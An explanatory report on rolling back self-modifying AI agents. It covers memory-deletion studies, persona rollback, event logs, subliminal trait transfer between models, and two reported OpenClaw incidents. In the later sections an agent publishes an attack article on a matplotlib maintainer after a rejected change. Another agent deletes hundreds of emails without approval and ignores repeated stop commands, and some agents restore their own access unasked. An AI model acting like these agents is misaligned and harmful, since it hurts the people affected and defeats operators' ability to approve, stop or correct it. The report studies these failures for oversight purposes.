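The weights W, the runtime policy C and the input together determine p_W(action | C, input), the probability of each action. The software then draws one action at random according to its sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most probable action. Suppose an operator resets W, all of C and the sampling settings to their values on 3 March and gives the agent an input from that day. The probabilities will then be the same as they were on 3 March. A single action may still differ because the draw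 is random, but over many runs the agent will choose each action about as often as it would have that day.

If the restored agent's behaviour differs from its behaviour at the time of the snapshot by more than chance, the snapshot must have left something out. The missing piece might be a search index built from newer memories, a file in the agent's working folder or another agent's notes. The operator can look for it by restoring these one at a time and repeating the test after each.

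An operator can restore a saved copy of the weights as exactly as a saved text policy. Text has the advantage when the operator wants to undo one change and keep the others, or doesn't yet know which change to undo.

Selective removal from weights fails for a simple reason. After T training steps,

W_T = W_0 + ΔW_1 + ΔW_2 + … + ΔW_T

A developer who kept every step could subtract ΔW_5, but the result would differ from a model trained without step 5, because training computed each later step from weights that already included it. Lessons stored as text have a similar problem, because earlier lessons influence the ones an agent writes later.

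### Removing one change

The ticket agent's loosely worded rule about unrecognised changes sends complaints about the app's redesign to Security. Suppose the agent reviews its records a month later, sees that most Security tickets were harmless, and adds a line to leave that queue until the end of the day. An operator then deletes the loose rule. The newer line remains, and the tickets it now delays are mostly about real break-ins.

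To measure such leftovers, researchers need to compare the repaired agent with one that never had the bad text. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) does this for stored facts. Deleting a record could leave its content in summaries the software had made from it. When the software had recorded each summary's sources, it could remove every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuild it from the remaining sources. The model then recovered none of the deleted content. This works only if the software has recorded every source, which is much harder when a model writes summaries in its own words.

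*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports similar results with two models. Deleting only the original record left as much of its information in the summaries as deleting nothing did. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned records, deleting them, and replacing them with a marker each removed the information completely.

Even a complete list of summaries may not be enough to remove a fact from memory. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in three memory systems by deleting the message in which a user had disclosed a fact, along with anything the system had derived from it. After the deletion, 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable from the rest of the memory, compared with 94% to 100% before. The share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, which made the deletion look effective. Only 1.8% of the supporting evidence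 was in the same conversation as the disclosure.

These experiments concern facts, not rules of behaviour. An agent that has followed a bad rule for weeks probably leaves similar evidence, because its records contain hundreds of examples of the rule in use. After an operator deletes the rule, the agent could relearn it from those examples.

The operator also has to find the right text to delete. *DriftGuard* (2026) replays the same situation with and without a suspected memory, using the same starting state and random seed. The software notes whether removing the memory changes the agent's action, stops an attack or a rule violation, or rescues a failed task. Because the agent may retrieve other memories differently each time, the software repeats the pair of replays R times and attributes the effect to the memory if

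number of pairs that show the effect > R / 2

A majority vote filters out chance results, but it can miss harm that occurs only some of the time. If removing a memory prevents a violation in 40% of pairs, a majority vote over five pairs will fail to identify that memory as a cause about two times in three.

Testing one memory at a time also fails when several have the same effect. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories. Biased memories made tool calls much worse, while neutral ones had little effect. A small share of biased memories could do nearly as much damage as a full set, so an operator who deleted nine out of ten biased memories might see almost no improvement and wrongly conclude that memory was not the cause.

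### Restoring the description but not the memory

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports the experiment in which most of a shift survived rollback. It divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, which gives the model its general abilities; post-training alignment, which shapes its defaults and refusals; self-narrative, the agent's written description of itself; memory, which holds what it stores from its work; and later changes to its weights or adapters.

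Tallam gives each layer four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them into a "governance load", a rough measure of how hard the layer is to control:

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

Influence here means how strongly the layer affects behaviour and the other layers.

| Layer | Part of the agent | Rate of change | Influence | Visibility | Reversibility | Load |
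|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | W | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | W | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Memory | C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Later weight changes | W | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Tallam stresses that the scores are illustrations, not measurements. The reversibility score of 0.10 for weight changes is hard to reconcile with a developer's ability to reload a saved copy of the model. If the developer saves a copy before every update and the score rises to 0.95, the load falls from 0.90 to 0.05. Regular backups of the memory would also reduce its load to 0.05. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the operator keeps backups.

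Tallam is mainly concerned about operators restoring only the layer that is easiest to see. While an altered self-description is in force, it influences which memories the agent stores. Restoring the old description leaves those memories in place, and they may keep the altered behaviour going.

To test this, Tallam gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini a description that called it careful and aware of uncertainty. An edited version called it concise and decisive and told it to minimise caveats. During a memory phase, users repeatedly told the agent that they valued speed and confidence, and the agent chose what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. The test consisted of five workplace decisions, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract with a vague clause before the end of the quarter. A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated each answer from 1 to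 7.

| Version of the agent | Preference for action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

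The edit and the memory raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0. After the restore it was still 5.4, so the share of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

The same calculation gives 0.65 for preference for action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. Each average is based on only five answers, and the judge could see which description was in use.

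This does not contradict the exact-restore argument, because Tallam restored one part of C and left another changed. The experiment is a useful warning that an agent may not be back to normal even when a comparison of its prompt files finds no differences. But it doesn't show that the edit caused the leftover shift. The users' messages asked for quick, decisive answers, and an agent that had kept its careful description throughout might have stored the same requests and changed just as much. Tallam did not test such an agent. It is also debatable whether an agent that remembers how its team likes to work has gone wrong.

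In a pilot experiment with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam replaced the judge with a calculation of the distance in meaning between each answer and the original agent's answer to the same task. The calculation used the cosine formula from the Goal Drift Index but did not halve the result.

The last column gives the distance after the restore divided by the distance with the edited description and memory. Tallam calculated this ratio for each of ten tasks in each of three runs, then averaged the 30 results.

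| Model | Edited description, no memory | Edited description and memory | Original restored, memory kept | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 | 0.80 |

These ratios are weaker evidence than 0.68, although they look stronger. The memory in the pilot was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks, so the edit could not have affected it. The restored agent differed from the original only in having these 50 extra items in its input. The items probably encouraged brevity, since GPT-4o mini's average answer shrank from 1,580 characters to 575.

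Tallam acknowledges that any change of context might explain the ratios, because the pilot had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the memory. A planned study of 2,700 answers includes one. But Tallam notes that clearing everything makes the input identical to the original agent's, so any remaining distance can only be sampling noise. The condition therefore cannot reveal a hidden residue.

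The planned study also includes a more informative control, filler text of the same length as the memory. This would show how much of the distance comes from adding any text at all, much as neutral memories do in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. To isolate the edit's lasting effect, researchers could give one agent the original description and another the edited version, show both the same messages, and let each write its own memories. They would then give both agents the original description and compare their answers.

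### Saved versions and event logs

Restoring the memory as well requires a copy from the right moment. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe software that saves an agent's entire memory after every write. They let agents take in a long series of conversations, then restored an earlier version of the memory and asked questions about that time. On the LoCoMo benchmark, agents built on three small models scored between 31% and 39%. The same models scored between 14% and 21% when the full history stayed in the input with an instruction to ignore the later part, so telling an agent to disregard a bad memory is a poor substitute for removing it.

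Su and colleagues also let users describe the version they wanted in ordinary language, for example by asking to undo an update about a certain topic. The software picked exactly the right version 20.5% of the time on LoCoMo. An operator can avoid such errors by giving a version number, but must first work out when the bad change happened.

A more detailed record makes that easier. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, software that records everything an agent does as an event in a log. Events include tool calls, model responses and changes to the agent's rules. The software can add events to the log but not alter old ones. It calculates the agent's current state by starting from nothing and applying the events in order:

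state_t = apply(state_{t−1}, event_t)

Replaying the logged events up to event 400 gives the state at that point. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so replay uses the recorded answers and makes no new calls. It therefore shows what the agent did, but not how the model would answer today. In a strict mode, the software also reruns the agent's code and reports the first event that differs from the log.

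An operator can fork the log to find out what would have happened without a change. The software copies the log up to a chosen event, and the agent continues from there with different settings. If a run has 200 steps and the operator changes something at step 150, the agent repeats only the steps from 150 onwards. The software then lists the differences between the two runs.

An operator could fork the ticket agent's log just before the agent adopted the loose rule and let it sort the same later tickets without that rule. The model gives new answers after the branching point, so two forks with identical settings can turn out differently. To see what difference the rule made, the operator would need several forks with it and several without it.

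Nakajima proposes using ActiveGraph for self-modifying agents but does not test this. The demonstration is an investment research task on three companies, with 671 events and only recorded responses. Repeated runs produced identical logs, which shows that replay works on this task but is little evidence that it would work for a live agent that edits itself for months. ActiveGraph also has to replay long histories from the beginning because it cannot yet shorten them.

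The log can help with selective removal because it can record which event triggered another. But if the ticket agent wrote its line about the Security queue while reviewing old tickets, the log might list only the review as the trigger. The operator would still have to notice that the loose rule had put most of those tickets in that queue.

### What no restore reaches

Restoring a saved version resets only what the operator's software can overwrite. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context together with the state of its environment, which can undo changes to files in an isolated workspace but can't recall a sent email or reverse a refund. Those actions can also affect the restored agent, because a customer may reply to an email that is no longer in the agent's context.

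AgentRewind keeps some information from failed attempts so that the agent does not repeat them. This is sensible when a task has gone wrong, but an operator removing a harmful lesson would have to make sure that the retained information didn't include it.

Text may also have spread to other agents. If the ticket agent shared its rule about unrecognised changes with an agent that handles refunds, restoring the ticket agent leaves the refund agent's copy in place. The refund agent might then pass the rule back. An operator needs a record of what each agent has sent to the others, and may have to restore several of them to the same point in time.

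When a company rents its model from a provider, it can save C but not W. If the provider changes or withdraws the model, restoring last month's prompts and memory pairs them with a model they have never run on. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested such pairings by giving three open-weight models the same self-description and memories. The models faced decisions in 12 regulated fields, often under pressure to break a rule. Each model also repeated the test in a fresh session, which showed how much its behaviour varied by chance.

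Across 5,760 runs, switching models sometimes changed how often the agent followed the rules by more than chance variation, and sometimes made no measurable difference. Before the runs, all three models had produced statements that they would comply fully. The stored text greatly improved compliance on one model and had almost no effect on the other two. The models came from different companies, so the measured effects may be larger than those of an ordinary update by one provider.

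Operators can use the exact-restore argument to detect such a change. They can record many answers to each of a set of test inputs, then repeat the test after a rollback. If the restore is complete and the agent still behaves differently, the likely cause is the model or the provider's settings. Operators who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the weights.

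### Traits that pass into later models

A restored agent may also leave records that developers later use to train a new model. Deleting every mention of the bad behaviour from those records might not stop the new model from learning it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

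Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They prompt a teacher model to say that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the prompt about the animal. In one test, the share of its answers naming wolves as a favourite rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

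The teacher's preference was in its prompt, which is part of C. A trait that exists only in an agent's runtime policy can therefore enter a later model's weights through the agent's output. Restoring the agent's prompt afterwards would not change the later model.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and the student to share a base model. A simplified calculation, in which the teacher's trait is a small change to its weights, shows why. Let θ be the weights that both models start from and θ + d the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. Let J be a table of how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in each weight. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs by minimising squared error, its first training step is

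s = η Jᵀ J d

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · s = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the outputs. This holds whether or not the inputs are related to the trait. The calculation does not apply if the models start from different weights, because the difference between them is then not a small step from a common point.

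Most of the evidence fits this condition. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's letter-counting score rose 16.8 percentage points after it learned from the teacher's answers to general instructions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models.

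But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer, though weaker, between small models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and data order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

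The effect also depends on details of training. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small adapter, and mostly disappeared when the training and testing prompts differed. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer after training all the weights of a small model. Both groups mainly studied harmless preferences for animals, so it is unclear how readily a habit such as granting too many refunds would pass through an agent's work records.

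The risk still matters for operators who plan to train an agent's lessons into its next base model, because they are likely to start from the model the agent already uses. A cautious operator would use a dated log to leave out everything the agent wrote while the bad change was in force, including records that look harmless. Starting from a different base model would probably reduce the risk further, but would require retesting the agent's prompts and memory.

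### Mistakes found late

The longer a bad change goes unnoticed, the more useful work a rollback undoes. Suppose the ticket agent adopts three edits a week and its operator discovers a harmful one after eight weeks. Restoring the version from before that edit also removes the 24 edits that followed it. ChronoMem deletes all later versions when it restores an old one, so an operator would need to copy them elsewhere first to keep them. Forking a log leaves the original run intact.

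The operator may not know which of the 25 edits caused the problem. Testing the version halfway through shows whether the problem began before or after that point, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the edit in at most five tests. However, if each test has a 90% chance of giving the right answer, all five will be right only 59% of the time. The method also assumes that a single edit caused the problem, and there may be no such edit if drift built up over many small changes.

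Deleting only the harmful edit would keep the other 24, but they all passed the gate while that edit was in force. Some may work only in combination with it, and others may be based on records that it distorted, like the instruction to leave Security tickets until the end of the day. A safer method is to restore the earlier version and put the 24 edits through the gate again, one at a time. If the gate runs the old and new versions on 50 tasks each, this takes 2,400 task runs, and an edit that passed before may now fail. If a weekly check had caught the harmful edit, the operator would have had to retest at most three later edits.

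## Reports from deployed agents

Weekly checks help only if the operator keeps dated copies of the agent's files. In one widely reported failure, an agent could edit its own instructions, and the operator did not know when two of the most combative lines had been added to them.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act through a person's accounts and tools. According to the United Nations University article *The Lobster in the Machine*, earlier tools for building agents required users to write code, while anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw. People can therefore run a self-editing agent without having built a gate or a set of test tasks.

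### How OpenClaw agents change their files

An OpenClaw agent starts each session with no memory of the last one and reads a set of text files to catch up. One of these, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character and rules, and both the operator and the agent can edit it. The default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve," as quoted by Shambaugh (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about one agent's failure. The series also reproduces that agent's SOUL.md.

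The reproduced file also includes an instruction for the agent to tell the user if it changes the text. The user still can't approve an edit beforehand, and being told about it depends on the agent following an instruction that it is free to delete.

Other files hold what the agent has learned. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Bau Lab's page about the agents it runs, describes daily journals, a curated long-term memory, firm rules, and files that track the agents' current state. The agents write the rules down because understanding a principle does not guarantee that they will follow it. All these files are part of C, the runtime policy.

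### An attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the case, notes that the change addressed a task labelled as a good first one for new contributors. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions and because he had prepared the task to give a beginner practice.

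The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, which attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. A second article, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), listed the agent's next steps, which included watching for Shambaugh's response, perhaps appealing to the other maintainers, and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The operator later described the agent's main job as finding and fixing bugs in scientific software. Campaigning for the rights of AI contributors was a new goal, although the agent stated it only in a blog post and soon published an apology.

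The operator came forward anonymously and described a "social experiment" with very little supervision. The agent scheduled its own reminders, wrote a blog so the operator could follow its work, and often received replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement as Shambaugh reproduces it includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is presumably missing a "not", since the sentences around it are denials.

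Activity records support part of this account. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it does not show who had the idea, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, a 20% probability that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% probability that a person wrote it while posing as an agent.

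### Who wrote the persona file

If the agent did act alone, its operator may have made it combative, or it may have made itself so. The table lists the relevant lines.

| Line in the published SOUL.md | Evidence of its origin |
|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The spelling mistake suggests a human author |
| "Champion Free Speech" | The text after it misspells "amendment", but the operator does not know when the line appeared or changed |
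| "Don't stand down" | The operator does not know when the line appeared or changed |
| "Have strong opinions" | OpenClaw's default file has "have opinions" |
| "This file is yours to evolve" | The line comes from OpenClaw's default file |

A person probably wrote at least some of the additions. Shambaugh thinks many other lines read like a model's prose, but this is weak evidence of self-editing, because the operator could have asked a chatbot to draft them before the agent ran. In a later post about its configuration, the agent claimed to have written the file, but then added, "Or maybe it was written for me." An agent that starts each session afresh can know who wrote the file only if one of its files records it.

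The operator also said that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and had absorbed material there. Other accounts' posts may therefore have ended up in its instructions while the operator was reading only its blog. Liu and colleagues found that conversation on Moltbook may leave agents' safety intact, but they did not study this agent. Some of the posts may also have come from people posing as agents, who produced 54% of Moltbook's activity according to an early Tsinghua University estimate that Shambaugh cites.

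He thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several lines, the agent added and changed others, and nobody paid close attention. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish that the agent edited any line that mattered. Shambaugh had asked for the history of SOUL.md before the operator came forward. Comparing a dated copy from the agent's first day with one from the day of the attack would have shown how much the file had changed, and a log of edits would have shown who made each change.

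The weights are uncertain too. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and each switch changed the agent's weights. Given what Kang and colleagues found about moving stored text between models, SOUL.md may have been harmless with some of these models but not with others.

### What a reviewer would have seen

A reviewer might well have approved the file. Shambaugh finds it remarkable mainly for how ordinary it is, since it contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. He also calls it "primed for drama", but he wrote that after the attack.

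The operator would have learned more from a test than from a reading. They could have had a mock maintainer reject correct code, first politely and then rudely, and looked at the agent's replies. A gate that only checked whether the code worked would have missed the problem, because the agent misbehaved after finishing the code.

The file did contain a limit, under the heading "The Only Real Rule": the agent was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game. Like Sophia's agent with its creed, this agent had to decide for itself what broke the rule, but it could also rewrite the rule. The operator had also told the agent to blog often, and it could publish without approval.

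The operator corrected the agent only after the attack, telling it to act more professionally when it reported negative reactions. It apologised, and Shambaugh knows of no further attacks, so a few words may have been enough to change its behaviour. But the attack stayed online after the apology, and the agent kept running for six days. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, and editing SOUL.md could not have changed those readers' minds.

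In a comment on GitHub, the agent asked what an operator could do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". An operator can, for example, take away the agent's permission to publish, restore an earlier SOUL.md if a copy exists, or switch the agent off.

### An instruction lost in a full inbox

In the second incident, also in February 2026, a rule disappeared without anyone editing it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well for weeks in her tests on a small practice inbox, but now began to trash and archive hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes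 only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a shorter version when the session grows too long for the model to take in at once. In a post that Willison reproduces, she wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

Some invented numbers show why the practice inbox gave no warning. Suppose that the model can hold 200,000 tokens and that an average email takes up 400. Fifty practice emails fill 20,000 tokens, so the software never has to shorten anything. Five thousand real emails fill two million, and the software might have to compact the session ten times. If the instruction survives each compaction with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it survives all ten is

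0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Weeks of success on short sessions provide no evidence about this risk. A gate can't detect it either if all its test tasks are short.

Yue had given her instruction in the conversation, so it was part of the input and not of C. The ticket agent's line about unfamiliar logins is safer from compaction because the scaffold adds it to the model's input again on every call. OpenClaw can keep such lines in a file called MEMORY.md. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, a second-hand account, reports that the file's contents effectively survive compaction and that the agent itself edited the file after the incident. If the agent recorded the approval rule there, it made the kind of improvement designers hope for from runtime policy by adding a readable line that responds to a known failure, though it could still delete or ignore that line.

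Compaction doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it at 6:01 not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03, in capitals, to stop again. These were the newest messages in the conversation, so compaction is unlikely to have removed them, yet the agent kept issuing commands. One of its notes to itself read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The software may have held her messages back until a batch of commands had finished, or the model may have received them and carried on anyway. CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, treats approving an action and stopping one as separate problems. It also points out that nobody has independently confirmed that compaction was the cause and that Yue's exact set-up is unknown.

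In a follow-up post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed something. If one remained, the agent would still have had an instruction to act after compaction removed the instruction to wait. She could test this on a copy of the inbox by running the agent with and without each suspect line.

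Whichever explanation is right, the scaffold could have prevented the deletions by enforcing read-only access until Yue approved a list of emails. A separate command to end the program would have let Yue stop the agent even though it was ignoring messages.

### Repairs that worked

Agents in daily use also make helpful changes. When one of Bau Lab's virtual machines restarted, the software that the agents' browser depended on was gone. The agents worked out what was missing, installed it and wrote a startup script to prevent the problem from recurring. After their email connection crashed another time, they logged in again and updated their settings at 3 a.m. without being asked.

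The startup script is a lasting addition to C, like the programs in Voyager's skill library. The email repair is more ambiguous, because an agent that restores its own access after a crash may also restore access that an operator has deliberately cut off, unless something outside the agent's reach prevents this.

These are single episodes chosen by the people who run the agents, so they don't give a success rate. *Agents of Chaos* presents more case studies from the same lab. The agents each had a human owner, and they had their own email accounts, persistent storage and broad access to isolated machines. According to the paper, there is little evidence about which failures emerge when agents run continuously, deal with real people and can modify themselves.

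Some OpenClaw users set stricter rules than Shambaugh's attacker had. In a comment its owner left on one of Shambaugh's posts, an agent called Ember said it had write access to its own SOUL.md. Ember and its owner had agreed on boundaries for the file, including a requirement to ask before acting externally. A rule like that might have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, but the agent can edit it, and Yue's agent failed to follow a similar request to wait for approval.

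None of these accounts lists the edits that an operator rejected, reverted or kept for months. Tayebati and colleagues' harness kept such records in experiments, and an operator could do the same with little effort by keeping the agent's files in Git and noting what each edit was meant to fix and what happened to it. A year of these records from a few dozen ordinary agents would be better evidence of whether people catch bad edits than another dramatic incident.

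### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and it may reveal a sequence of events that nobody thought to test, such as a safe trial on a small inbox followed by compaction on a large one. It cannot tell an operator how likely the failure is. If k cases have come to light among n agents, and people notice and report a share r of all such cases, the true rate is roughly

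k / (r n)

Even when everyone agrees on what happened, the estimated attack rate can vary a hundredfold depending on the assumed number of agents and reporting rate. One reported attack among 1,000 agents gives a rate of 0.1% if every attack is reported. Among 100,000 agents, the rate is 0.001%, or 0.01% if people report only one attack in ten.

The share r is particularly hard to guess. Shambaugh already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, recognised that one had written the attack, and had time to write a reply the same day. He considers himself unusually well prepared. Another target might have thought an angry stranger wrote the article, and the incident would never have been counted as an agent's failure. Yue's mistake became news partly because her job is to make AI systems safe. Successes are even less likely to be reported, because owners have little reason to post about an agent that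 waits for approval as instructed.

The two incidents also do not show whether agents that update their weights would have done better, since neither included such an agent for comparison. Training might have given Yue's agent a habit of asking before it deletes, which compaction could not have removed. Training might also have taught crabby-rathbun to fight every rejection. In that case, there would have been no SOUL.md for the operator to publish and for strangers to compare line by line with the default.

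Researchers could learn more by rerunning these cases. To test whether "Don't stand down" contributed to the attack, they could give the same model the same rejection many times, with and without that line, and count the hostile replies. They would need to know which model crabby-rathbun was running that day and what SOUL.md contained. Yue's case is easier to reconstruct. Researchers could fill an inbox with thousands of harmless emails, tell the agent to wait, through the conversation in half of the runs and through MEMORY.md in the other half, and count how often it deletes something without asking.
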